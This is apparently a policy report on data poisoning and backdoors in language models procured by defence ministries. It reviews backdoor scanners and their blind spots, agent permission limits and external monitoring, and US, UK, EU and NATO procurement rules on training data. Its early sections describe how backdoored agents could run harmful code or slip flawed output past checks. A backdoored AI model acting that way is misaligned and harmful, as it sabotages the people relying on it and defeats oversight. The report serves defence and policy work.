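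0.8^13 ≈ 0.055

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct and would worry a defence buyer more than ones that produce a fixed phrase.

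The scanner's design also assumes that the model learned its backdoor in fine-tuning. A model might memorise a few hundred web pages among trillions of tokens much less strongly than examples from a short fine-tuning run, which would leave the scanner less to find.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), other researchers tested the scanner's premise on a model in which they had planted a backdoor triggered by a way of talking about a topic. Of 512 short texts the model generated, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The researchers tested only the text-generation step, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for the whole scanner, but it suggests that the 88% figure won't hold for every kind of trigger.

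### Who can open the model

These detectors, probes and scanners all use the model's files or its internal activity. Both are available to a buyer of an open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but not to a customer who uses a closed model through an API. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on closed models.

When a closed model runs on a classified network, the government controls the servers, but the contract may not let its staff inspect the model's files. A buyer who wants to run a scanner should negotiate that right before signing. Otherwise, the supplier could run the scanner itself or let an independent laboratory do so. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated testing team or a certification body examine models before critical use. In June 2026, the White House ordered work on testing methods.

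A clean scan result means little without evidence of which backdoors the scanner can detect. A buyer could ask the supplier to plant several harmless backdoors in copies of the same model, including some that produce varied responses, and to report how many the scanner detected. Such a test matters most for the largest commercial models, because the published tests only cover models of up to 14 billion parameters.

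A few methods need only the model's answers. Reese and colleagues describe one that prompts a model to set out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, on the theory that a backdoor produces its response directly from the trigger. They give no detection rate. The method relies on the suspect model's own reasoning and can detect a backdoor only when a trigger is present.

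### When nobody can clear the model

For now, a buyer of a leading closed model probably can't establish that it has no backdoor, but can instead try to limit the harm one could do. Reese and colleagues advise against relying on any single safeguard. They recommend checking where the model and its data came from, filtering its inputs and outputs during use, and monitoring it continuously for strange behaviour.

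Limits matter most for agents. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run harmful code. Giving agents few permissions, as Hu and colleagues advise, guards against this.

An agent that summarises port reports, for example, needs to read one folder and write to another, but not to delete files, install software or contact an outside server. If the operating system blocks those actions, a backdoor that attempts one of them fails, even if nobody has discovered the trigger. The blocked attempt also leaves investigators a record to start from.

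The checks should run outside the model and cover every action, since reports from a model with a backdoor can't be trusted. For agents, Reese and colleagues call for monitoring the whole process, including settings and messages between agents, as well as the input text. They describe one system in which agents inspect each other's reasoning. This would probably work better if the agents used models from different developers, because copies of one model would share any backdoor.

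An agent should ask a person to confirm only the few actions that are hard to undo, because someone who has to approve hundreds of routine commands a day will soon stop reading them.

These restrictions don't help when the harm is in work the agent is allowed to do. A summary that leaves out a warning, or code with a subtle flaw, would pass every permission check, and only a reviewer who knows the subject is likely to catch it.

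## US defence procurement: Section 1513 and the June 2026 presidential memorandum

A defence ministry can limit an agent's permissions by itself, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to find out how the supplier filtered its training data. Ministries usually secure that cooperation by writing it into the contract. In December 2025 the US Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors, and named data poisoning among the risks to cover. A year later, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any.

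### Two sections of the 2026 defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and two neighbouring sections deal with AI security.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for the AI it uses. The policy has to address threats specific to AI, such as model tampering, instructions hidden in text that a model will read, and supply chain attacks. Data poisoning isn't on the list, though it could count as a supply chain attack. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The Pentagon had to review its practices and report any gaps to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026.

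In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress requires the Pentagon to write a framework of security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, theft and "data poisoning risks", which the section lists beside counterfeit parts as a danger to the supply chain. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mistakenly attributes the term "data poisoning" to Section 1512.) The Pentagon must then make contractors follow the framework, either by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the source of the standard clauses in defence contracts, or by "other similar action".

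That alternative could matter a lot, because a new DFARS clause alone could miss some of the companies whose models the Pentagon most wants. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of deal that the DFARS mostly doesn't govern. Section 1513 applies to any "contract or other agreement", so the Pentagon has the authority to put the same terms into these deals.

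Other parts of the act address the problem less directly. Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. The ban depends on who made the model, so it does not affect an American model trained on Chinese state media. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states.

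For intelligence agencies, Section 6602(d) requires model contract terms covering "rights related to artificial intelligence dataset requirements", according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Such terms would be useful if they let an agency question a developer about its training data, but the phrase could mean only that an agency keeps the rights to its own data.

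### Does the law cover pretraining data?

Section 1513 covers any AI system that the Pentagon acquires, along with the components involved in developing and deploying it. Congress's examples include source code, model weights and "data used in the development of such system". That phrase easily covers pretraining data, since nobody can make a large language model without it. The section has no exception for public text or for data that a developer collected before it had a contract. Congress also told the Pentagon to consider the risks of "using commercial software", so it evidently had commercial products in mind.

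A supplier that wanted to keep its pretraining data out of the rules would still have some arguments:

- The Pentagon may not have "acquired" the model. If it pays for access to a model that the supplier still owns, the supplier could say that it sold a service and not a system. This seems weak, because the section gives priority to the most capable AI systems, and their makers seldom sell them outright.
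- The contractor may not be the developer. The rules would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. A contractor that builds a product on someone else's open-weight model may never have seen the training data. Palantir uses Nvidia's Nemotron, for example. Nvidia has its own agreement with the Pentagon, so officials could question it directly, but they would have no such hold over a developer without one.
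- Pretraining may fall outside the contracted work. The requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each company handles and to the tasks it performs. This sensibly spares a cloud company that only stores the weights from having to answer questions about training data. But a developer could also say that it finished pretraining before it signed, and that its only task under the contract is deployment.

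The argument about contracted work is probably the most serious. A rule limited to work under the contract would cover the data used to tune the government's version but not the web text used in earlier training. The Pentagon could prevent this by stating in the rule that the data duties apply to the model's developer, no matter when the training took place.

Even a rule that clearly covered pretraining data might do little about poisoning. Congress wants security to be proportionate to the risk that the technology will be stolen or tampered with, and wants the framework to build on existing cybersecurity schemes where feasible. One of these is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their own computers. If the Pentagon simply extended CMMC to training data, developers would have to protect their stored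 data from theft and intrusion, but they could still meet the requirement with data that was poisoned before they collected it, such as the harbour authority's page, which already gave the wrong channel depth when the crawler saved it.

The comparison with counterfeit parts suggests a better rule. A buyer worried about counterfeits asks where the parts came from and tests some of them, rather than only checking the supplier's security. For training data, the closest equivalents are a developer's source records, the share of harmless test passages that got through its filters, and the results of any harmless backdoors it planted in its own training runs. Section 1513 lets the Pentagon demand this kind of evidence but doesn't require it to.

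### Weighing security against delay

Before imposing any requirement, the Pentagon must weigh the costs of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, read the section as giving the risks at least as much weight as speed, but doubt that the Pentagon will read it that way. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Lawfare, he has also promised the world's leading models on every Pentagon network "very soon".

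A requirement to screen web text for poisoning is likely to do badly in such a comparison. The harm from delay is easy to describe, since staff have to wait for a better model while an adversary may already have one. The benefit of screening is much harder to quantify. No government appears to have confirmed an attack on a defence system through poisoned web text, and no published experiment has planted a backdoor in a leading commercial model this way, so officials would have few numbers to justify the requirement.

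The outcome should depend on which requirement the official is considering. Making a developer filter its web data again and repeat pretraining would be extremely expensive and could take months, so it would be hard to justify without strong evidence of poisoning. Running harmless test passages through the developer's existing filters need not delay anything, because the developer can do it while the Pentagon uses the model. Planting harmless backdoors has to wait for the developer's next pretraining run, but it need not delay the current model either. If the Pentagon weighed all protection against poisoning as a single item, the cost of retraining could count against the two cheaper measures.

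### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The new memorandum required agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay" and gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing processes for the "rapid onboarding" of models from several vendors.

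The main security provision requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Read literally, this prohibits backdoors, because an adversary that has planted one and knows the trigger can degrade the system, even if it never does. But a contract clause can't ensure that a model has no backdoor when neither party has a reliable way to find one.

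A slant doesn't fit the wording as well. It is in the model before delivery, so nobody changes the system afterwards, and the adversary can't turn it on or off. It is also arguable whether a slanted model counts as degraded. A separate provision forbids agencies to develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias", but this restricts what agencies do themselves and doesn't obviously cover a slant that a commercial model picked up from foreign state media.

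The memorandum never mentions data poisoning or training data, though its definitions include "data pipelines and labeling systems" among the layers of technology that AI security should protect. Agencies could still address pretraining data in two documents that the memorandum orders within 120 days. One is a joint strategy that sets baseline security practices for AI. The other is a set of standard methods for testing national security AI, which could include scans for simple backdoors and comparisons of a model's answers in different languages. The NSA has a part in both, and its 2025 data security guidance already warns about malicious material in web data.

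The memorandum also directs agencies to start sharing AI data and models through joint exchanges. If one agency found a poisoned model, an exchange could make it easier to identify other agencies that had it. But an exchange could also spread a poisoned model to agencies that never tested it themselves.

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a tension between faster adoption and stricter accountability, and says the memorandum assumes that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". If testing runs alongside deployment instead of being required first, analysts may use a model with a hidden backdoor for months before the tests are finished.

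The official timetable points to parallel testing. The purchasing review was due in October 2026. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it isn't due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The framework will cover documentation of how developers made their models, so it may be the Pentagon's first routine check on training data. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil meets that threshold easily, but a model used by a few dozen targeting analysts might not.

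### What the supply-chain power has been for

The memorandum's security provision covers companies as well as adversaries, probably because of the contract dispute that led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

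A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges split two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

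The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that those policies will probably become contract requirements.

The government worried about what Anthropic, a known American supplier, might do to its own model, not about where the training data came from. The worry with data poisoning is that an outsider has already tampered with the model without the supplier noticing.

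The Pentagon might be able to use the same power against a supplier whose model turned out to be poisoned, but it would be a poor remedy. The supplier would be a victim of the attack, and the threat of exclusion would give other developers a reason not to report any poisoning they found. Switching to a competitor might not help, since the competitor could have trained its model on the same web pages.

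### What has appeared so far

Most of the deadlines have passed. The table shows what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Item | Due | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 policy | 16 June 2026 | Unclear whether the Pentagon has adopted it |
| Section 1512 report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | Unclear whether the Pentagon has sent it |
| Section 1513 framework | No deadline | No published version known |
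| Section 1513 contract rule | No deadline | No published rule known |
| Section 1513 update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | No public copy known |
| NSPM-11 purchasing review | 3 October 2026 | No public result known |
| NSPM-11 security baseline | 3 October 2026 | No published version known |
| NSPM-11 testing methods | 3 October 2026 | No published version known |
| CMMC, the existing certification scheme | In force | In new contracts since November 2025, without a known extension to AI |

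The gaps don't prove that anyone missed a deadline, because the Pentagon could have finished all of this work without outsiders knowing. Congress asked for the report and update to go to committees, but didn't require the Pentagon to publish them. White House officials review the security baseline and the testing methods before publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified.

Contractors have to be able to read a contract rule, and the Pentagon normally publishes changes to the DFARS. The lack of a published change is therefore fairly good evidence that no general rule under Section 1513 binds AI contractors yet. Individual agreements may already have terms about training data, but their full text is mostly secret.

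Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the CMMC certification scheme began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finalise. That act became law in December 2019, and the Pentagon began putting the certification into new contracts almost six years later. At the same pace, AI requirements under Section 1513 would arrive in late 2031. They should come sooner, because the Pentagon can now extend an existing scheme, but Congress set no deadline for them.

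### Bills before Congress

Two Senate bills from 2026 would make contractors report security problems. The earlier one, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, deals with poisoning more directly. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. A company that supplies a frontier model (one of the most advanced) would have 72 hours to report the poisoning or manipulation of its training data, its fine-tuning data or the documents that its model looks up, and seven days to report a backdoor. The Pentagon would then have to notify Congress.

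This would be hard to apply to web data because every large web crawl contains propaganda and deliberate nonsense. A developer that took the wording literally would be reporting constantly. The bill requires the Pentagon to publish examples and explain what makes an incident serious enough to report. It might be sensible to require a report only when the developer has reason to think someone planted text to change a model, and that text reached the training set of a model the Pentagon uses.

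*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed in October. The act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training, and report any unauthorised access to, or sabotage of, their data or models. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. As in the June bill, they would have 72 hours to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities.

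As its title suggests, the October bill is mainly about spies and disloyal staff. Someone can publish false text on a website without access to the developer's systems, and that would be hard to call sabotage of the developer's data. A backdoor that the text left in the model could still count as a material vulnerability. An amendment drafted in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) similarly proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage.

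Under both Senate bills, the reporting period begins when a company discovers a problem. A developer that never looks for poisoned text has nothing to report, while one that searches thoroughly takes on more paperwork and risks embarrassment. Reporting duties would therefore work better alongside a duty to test, which Section 1513 could supply.

The defence act for fiscal year 2027 is further along than either bill, but it wasn't law when the House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December 2026. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including temporary government funding (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

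Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) sets out a pilot of "automated data security posture management technologies" for AI systems. These products usually locate an organisation's stored data and check who can access it. They could help protect the documents that a Pentagon system retrieves, but would reveal little about the web text in a supplier's pretraining data.

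The House and Senate committee drafts from earlier in the year also had provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Such internal reporting would probably do more against poisoning than the pilot. If one command noticed that a model behaved strangely when a certain phrase appeared, it could warn every other office using the same model.

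## Procurement rules in US civilian agencies, Britain, the EU and NATO

Most of the models that the Pentagon uses are also sold to other customers, and developers pretrain each model once for all buyers. If a civilian buyer or regulator required a developer to check or document the web text it trains on, military buyers would benefit too. Whether an existing rule does this depends on whether it names data poisoning, covers pretraining data, binds the supplier, and applies to defence and intelligence buyers.

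### What the White House budget office tells agencies to ask

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has two current memoranda on buying AI. The first is M-25-22, from April 2025. According to the OECD's summary, its main contract terms stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data, define ownership, and protect privacy. These terms cover what a vendor does with the government's data, and have little to do with what the vendor's model had already learned.

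The second is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which Vought (2025) issued as OMB's director. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but it does not mention poisoning. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and a "card" summarising the model, the system or the data. Only the card is likely to describe training, and Vought notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card.

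An agency that wants more assurance may also choose to ask what the developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, and whether any training took place abroad. The memorandum discourages demands for sensitive technical data.

The memorandum could still help against slants, though a backdoor would probably go unnoticed. The memorandum lets agencies ask for bias test results, and says that some uses will need benchmarks that compare performance across languages. Waight and colleagues used such comparisons to find that models were more favourable to China in Chinese. The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" ideological judgements, which wouldn't cover a slant planted by an outsider. But the truthfulness principle applies to the model's answers whatever caused them, and an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation.

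M-26-04 covers the military departments but exempts "national security systems", where it only encourages agencies to follow it. The legal definition of these systems includes those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons, and anything classified, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll and personnel. A Pentagon chatbot that only handled personnel paperwork could therefore fall under the memorandum, while Maven, which the military has used for targeting, would not. GenAI.mil is harder to classify because the Pentagon has said little about what people use it for. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

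### A clause about the government's own data

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many agencies buy through. On 1 October 2026 it issued a clause on language models without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) details the timing.

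The GSA's proposed AI contract clause deals with safeguarding "Government Data". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft defined this as whatever the government submits to the model and whatever the model produces in reply. That definition excludes web text the model learned from years earlier. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also expressly protected a contractor's existing "Background Data" and excused contractors from documenting trade secrets. Developers could have used the trade-secret exception to avoid disclosing where their training data came from and how they processed it.

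The draft's reach down the supply chain would be worth copying. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the draft's duties pass down the whole chain, to developers who may have no contract with the government themselves. A rule on training data would need the same reach, because the contractor is often a reseller or integrator that has never seen the data. The Pentagon can buy through GSA's contracts, so the clause may appear in some defence purchases.

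### Thirty days of testing for hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers the release of new models rather than their purchase. It encourages developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order does not require this and disclaims any intention to create a licensing system.

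The testing covers cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies were to develop a classified benchmark to determine whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". During the review period, they can then examine how people could use the model to attack or defend computer systems.

Such a test measures how well a model can hack, and a hidden backdoor might not affect the score. The government could use the same 30 days to scan for simple backdoors or compare the model's answers in several languages, if the developer agreed and gave it enough access. The NSA, which helped write the 2025 advice on poisoned web data, is one of the agencies designing the process. The Congressional Research Service says developers who take part may face more probing questions about their training data.

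Developers may face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to the same report, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But in that case too, the government was worried about what the model could do, not about its training data.

### Britain's defence policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence has the most demanding rules on training data of any buyer considered here. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, gives data poisoning as an example of a security risk particular to AI, and requires staff to analyse such risks as early as they can. It also says that the provenance of all data used to train and test a system, explicitly including third-party data, "must be assured and documented", partly to ensure that an adversary has not planted weaknesses in it.

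Read literally, the requirement would rule out nearly every commercial language model. A supplier can record which pages it collected, but nobody can give an assurance that trillions of tokens of web text contain nothing planted. The policy has some flexibility to deal with this:

- Staff may tailor a requirement that an AI system can't meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk.
- A cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects, and asks teams that fall short to plan a route to compliance.
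- Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope where the material they produce carries little risk. Decision-support tools are in scope, so the same underlying model might escape the policy when it drafts a meeting note and come under it when it helps to plan an operation.

Tailoring seems the most likely route for a large commercial model. It is a reasonable response to a requirement that cannot be met, but it makes the outcome depend on how well an official understands the risk. A 2025 parliamentary inquiry found that AI expertise had limited influence on procurement decisions, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS.

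JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, including those in Defence Intelligence, but not the separate intelligence agencies such as MI6 and GCHQ. It binds a supplier only if staff put its requirements into a contract. CSIS reports that the ministry's standard contract conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and that none covers training data or model weights. An official may therefore have to document where the data came from without having a contractual right to find out.

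CSIS recommends new clauses on rights to training data. It also suggests that suppliers deposit the data with a neutral third party, so that the ministry could recover it if a supplier failed or refused access. The deposit is meant to ensure continuity, but it would also let someone search the data after a report of poisoning. The leading developers would surely resist the deposit. CSIS also proposes that suppliers disclose their supply chains, covering the models and components in a product and the countries where the computing takes place, but it doesn't mention the websites that the training text comes from.

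The ministry already has documents that could record better evidence. Its Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 with templates for model cards, and it also expects data and system cards, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*. A data card could list crawl dates and the results of filter tests. The ministry also tests models under realistic and hostile conditions in its AI Model Arena, which could reveal a slant but probably not a backdoor. There is also little time for checks, because the ministry has put AI purchases through a three-month fast track since April 2026. Larger contracts used to take six and a half years on average.

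### A record of every page

The British government also has a voluntary code for all sectors, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Because of that risk, it says developers should document how they obtained public training data, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

The code became the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI adopted in December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), warns that public training data might be poisoned and that developers are likely to discover this only after training, "if at all". Developers "shall" therefore document how they got the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record "should" include at least the source, such as the address of each scraped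 page, and the date and time of collection.

These records help a developer check, after someone reports an attack, whether it collected the affected pages, though they do not keep poisoned text out. In the example of the harbour authority's hacked website, they would show whether the developer had copied the page while the intruder controlled it. Without them, the developer would have to search its data for the poisoned text, which is harder if curation has altered the wording.

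ETSI's standards require ("shall") developers who claim compliance to keep a record of public data, but only recommend ("should") showing it to the organisation that runs the system. A developer could therefore comply fully without showing the record to a defence ministry. Other provisions would help a buyer more. Organisations that plan to use a released model must rerun their own evaluations of it, and anyone who works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence.

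National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't make the standard compulsory for companies. The standard doesn't exclude defence, so a defence ministry is free to use it. The British government promised on the web page for its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to bring the code into line with ETSI's work. techUK expected this to happen soon when it published *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) in January, but the government's page still listed no update in May.

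### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a product law, so it puts duties on the companies that sell AI in Europe. Several of these duties concern training data, and those in Articles 15 and 53 are the most relevant to poisoned web text.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning as a threat to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help police judge the reliability of evidence or officials examine asylum claims. Providers of these systems must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The article also covers attacks on pretrained components, so a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's language model can't ignore the possibility that the model was poisoned. In practice, the company may have little evidence beyond the developer's assurances. Article 10 adds rules on how providers of these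 systems manage training and testing data, including the data's origin.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. On that timetable, neither article bound anyone in late 2026. ETSI's standard cites the AI Act only for information, and its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU law behind it. Following the standard is therefore good practice, but it doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies with Article 15.

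Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the category that includes the large commercial language models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. It doesn't mention poisoning. New models have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

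The public summaries are thin, as AIAL's grades show, but Article 53 also requires documents that the public doesn't see. The developer has to keep a technical file that covers the provenance of the data, how it was filtered, and what the developer did to detect unsuitable sources. EU regulators can ask for it. Companies that build the model into their own systems are entitled to a shorter version, which also covers provenance and curation. (Developers of most free, open-source models don't have to produce either document, though they still have to publish the summary.)

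### One model, two kinds of customer

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the act's preamble, the provider of a system sold for both military and civilian purposes still has to comply.

The preamble refers to AI systems and Article 53 covers the models inside them, but the same logic should apply. The developer's duties begin when it puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and a later sale to an army doesn't cancel them. If a European defence ministry used the same GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sells to businesses, OpenAI would still have to publish its summary and keep its technical file.

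A version that the developer tuned for defence ministries and sold only to them would probably fall outside the act. The summary for the civilian model would still describe the pretraining data the two versions share, but not the extra tuning.

The ministry's own use of the model is exempt from the act, so no regulator checks that use for signs of poisoning. Regulators can demand the technical file, but the act gives the ministry no right to see it. A defence contractor might get the shorter version of the file if it also sold a civilian product based on the model. A contractor that makes only military systems has a weaker claim, because its product is outside the act. In either case, the simplest solution is for the ministry to ask for the file in its contract. The developer must already have the file, so it would find it hard to argue that producing it costs too much.

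Once Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies, a company that sells a high-risk system to a border agency will have a legal duty to guard against data poisoning, but a company that sells a purely military system to an army will not, even if both systems are built on the same model.

### NATO

NATO doesn't appear to have published any standard or procurement rule setting requirements for training data. Its 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for systems to be traceable and reliable, but they are too general to establish what a supplier should record about a web crawl.

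In 2024 the Ministry of Defence wrote that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. No published version seems to exist, so it isn't clear whether the standard will cover poisoning or the sources of pretraining data. Meanwhile, in 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven for its military headquarters. Unless that contract has unpublished terms on training data, NATO is relying on the supplier's practices and on whatever its member states require.

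### How the rules compare

The table shows the position in early December 2026, with the American defence rules included for comparison.

| Rules | Names data poisoning? | Reaches pretraining data? | Binds the supplier? | Applies to defence and intelligence buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence: Section 1513 and NSPM-11 | Section 1513 does, NSPM-11 doesn't | Probably, under Section 1513 | Not until agencies write contract terms | Yes (Section 1513 covers only the Pentagon) |
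| OMB memoranda | M-26-04 doesn't | Only through optional questions | Yes, through contract terms | Not for national security systems |
| GSA clause | Unclear, as its subject is government data | Apparently not | Yes, in contracts that include it | When they buy through GSA |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not a stated aim of the testing | No | No | Not a buying rule, though the Pentagon and NSA take part |
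| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes | Only through a contract | Defence ministry only |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes | No, unless a contract requires it | They may choose to use it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems | From December 2027 at the earliest | Not for exclusively military or security systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | No | Yes | Yes | Duties remain if the developer also sells the model to civilians |
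| NATO | No published rule found | No published rule found | No published rule found | No published rule found |

The rules that cover poisoned web text in most detail don't yet bind suppliers, and Article 53, the one binding duty on pretraining data, doesn't mention poisoning. A defence ministry could close much of that gap without new legislation by writing EN 304 223 into its contracts. The British ministry is closer to doing this, since JSP 936 already directs programmes to adopt civil standards where possible. The contract would have to require the developer to share the records, which ETSI only recommends, or at least to search them when the ministry reports a suspect page. It would also have to cover pretraining that finished before the contract began. A developer that never kept the address and date of each page can't recreate them all for models already on sale, so the ministry might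 get complete records only with the next generation of models.

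## The proposal to keep military systems apart from commercial models

With better contracts, a defence ministry would know more about the web text used to train a model, but the model would still have learned from that text. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) suggested in *Mind the Gap* that armed forces might have to stop relying on such models. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

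### The argument from traceability

*Mind the Gap* is about foundation models, a term for general-purpose models that includes large language models. Part of it concerns personal information in training data, which could help an adversary find and track people. The part that bears on poisoning says that commercial models give adversaries new ways to attack military systems:

- Military and other safety-critical systems need traceability, meaning that the maker documents everything that goes into a product, so that a buyer can be sure nobody has compromised any step.
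- Commercial models don't have it. Their developers collect web pages from unknown sources and use large numbers of workers to write examples and rate answers, and any of these people could do damage.
- Later fine-tuning and guardrails can't make up for this, because researchers keep finding attacks that work on all existing models.
- Military and commercial models may therefore have to be separate.

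The paper adds that an adversary can study the public version of a model that the military has adapted. It also quotes Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

For web poisoning, the paper relies mainly on Carlini and colleagues' dataset study, and repeats its claim that an attacker can "guarantee" that malicious examples will appear in web-scale datasets. That claim is too strong for ordinary web text. Graf and colleagues later put the chance at about 0.13% for a passage on a random crawled page. But the traceability argument depends only on nobody being able to rule poisoning out, however unlikely it is, and nobody can yet do that for any leading commercial model.

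Khlaaf and colleagues propose that policymakers assess whether "military-exclusive" models can be built without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and keep intelligence safer. They concede that these models would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe the output could still extract information from it.

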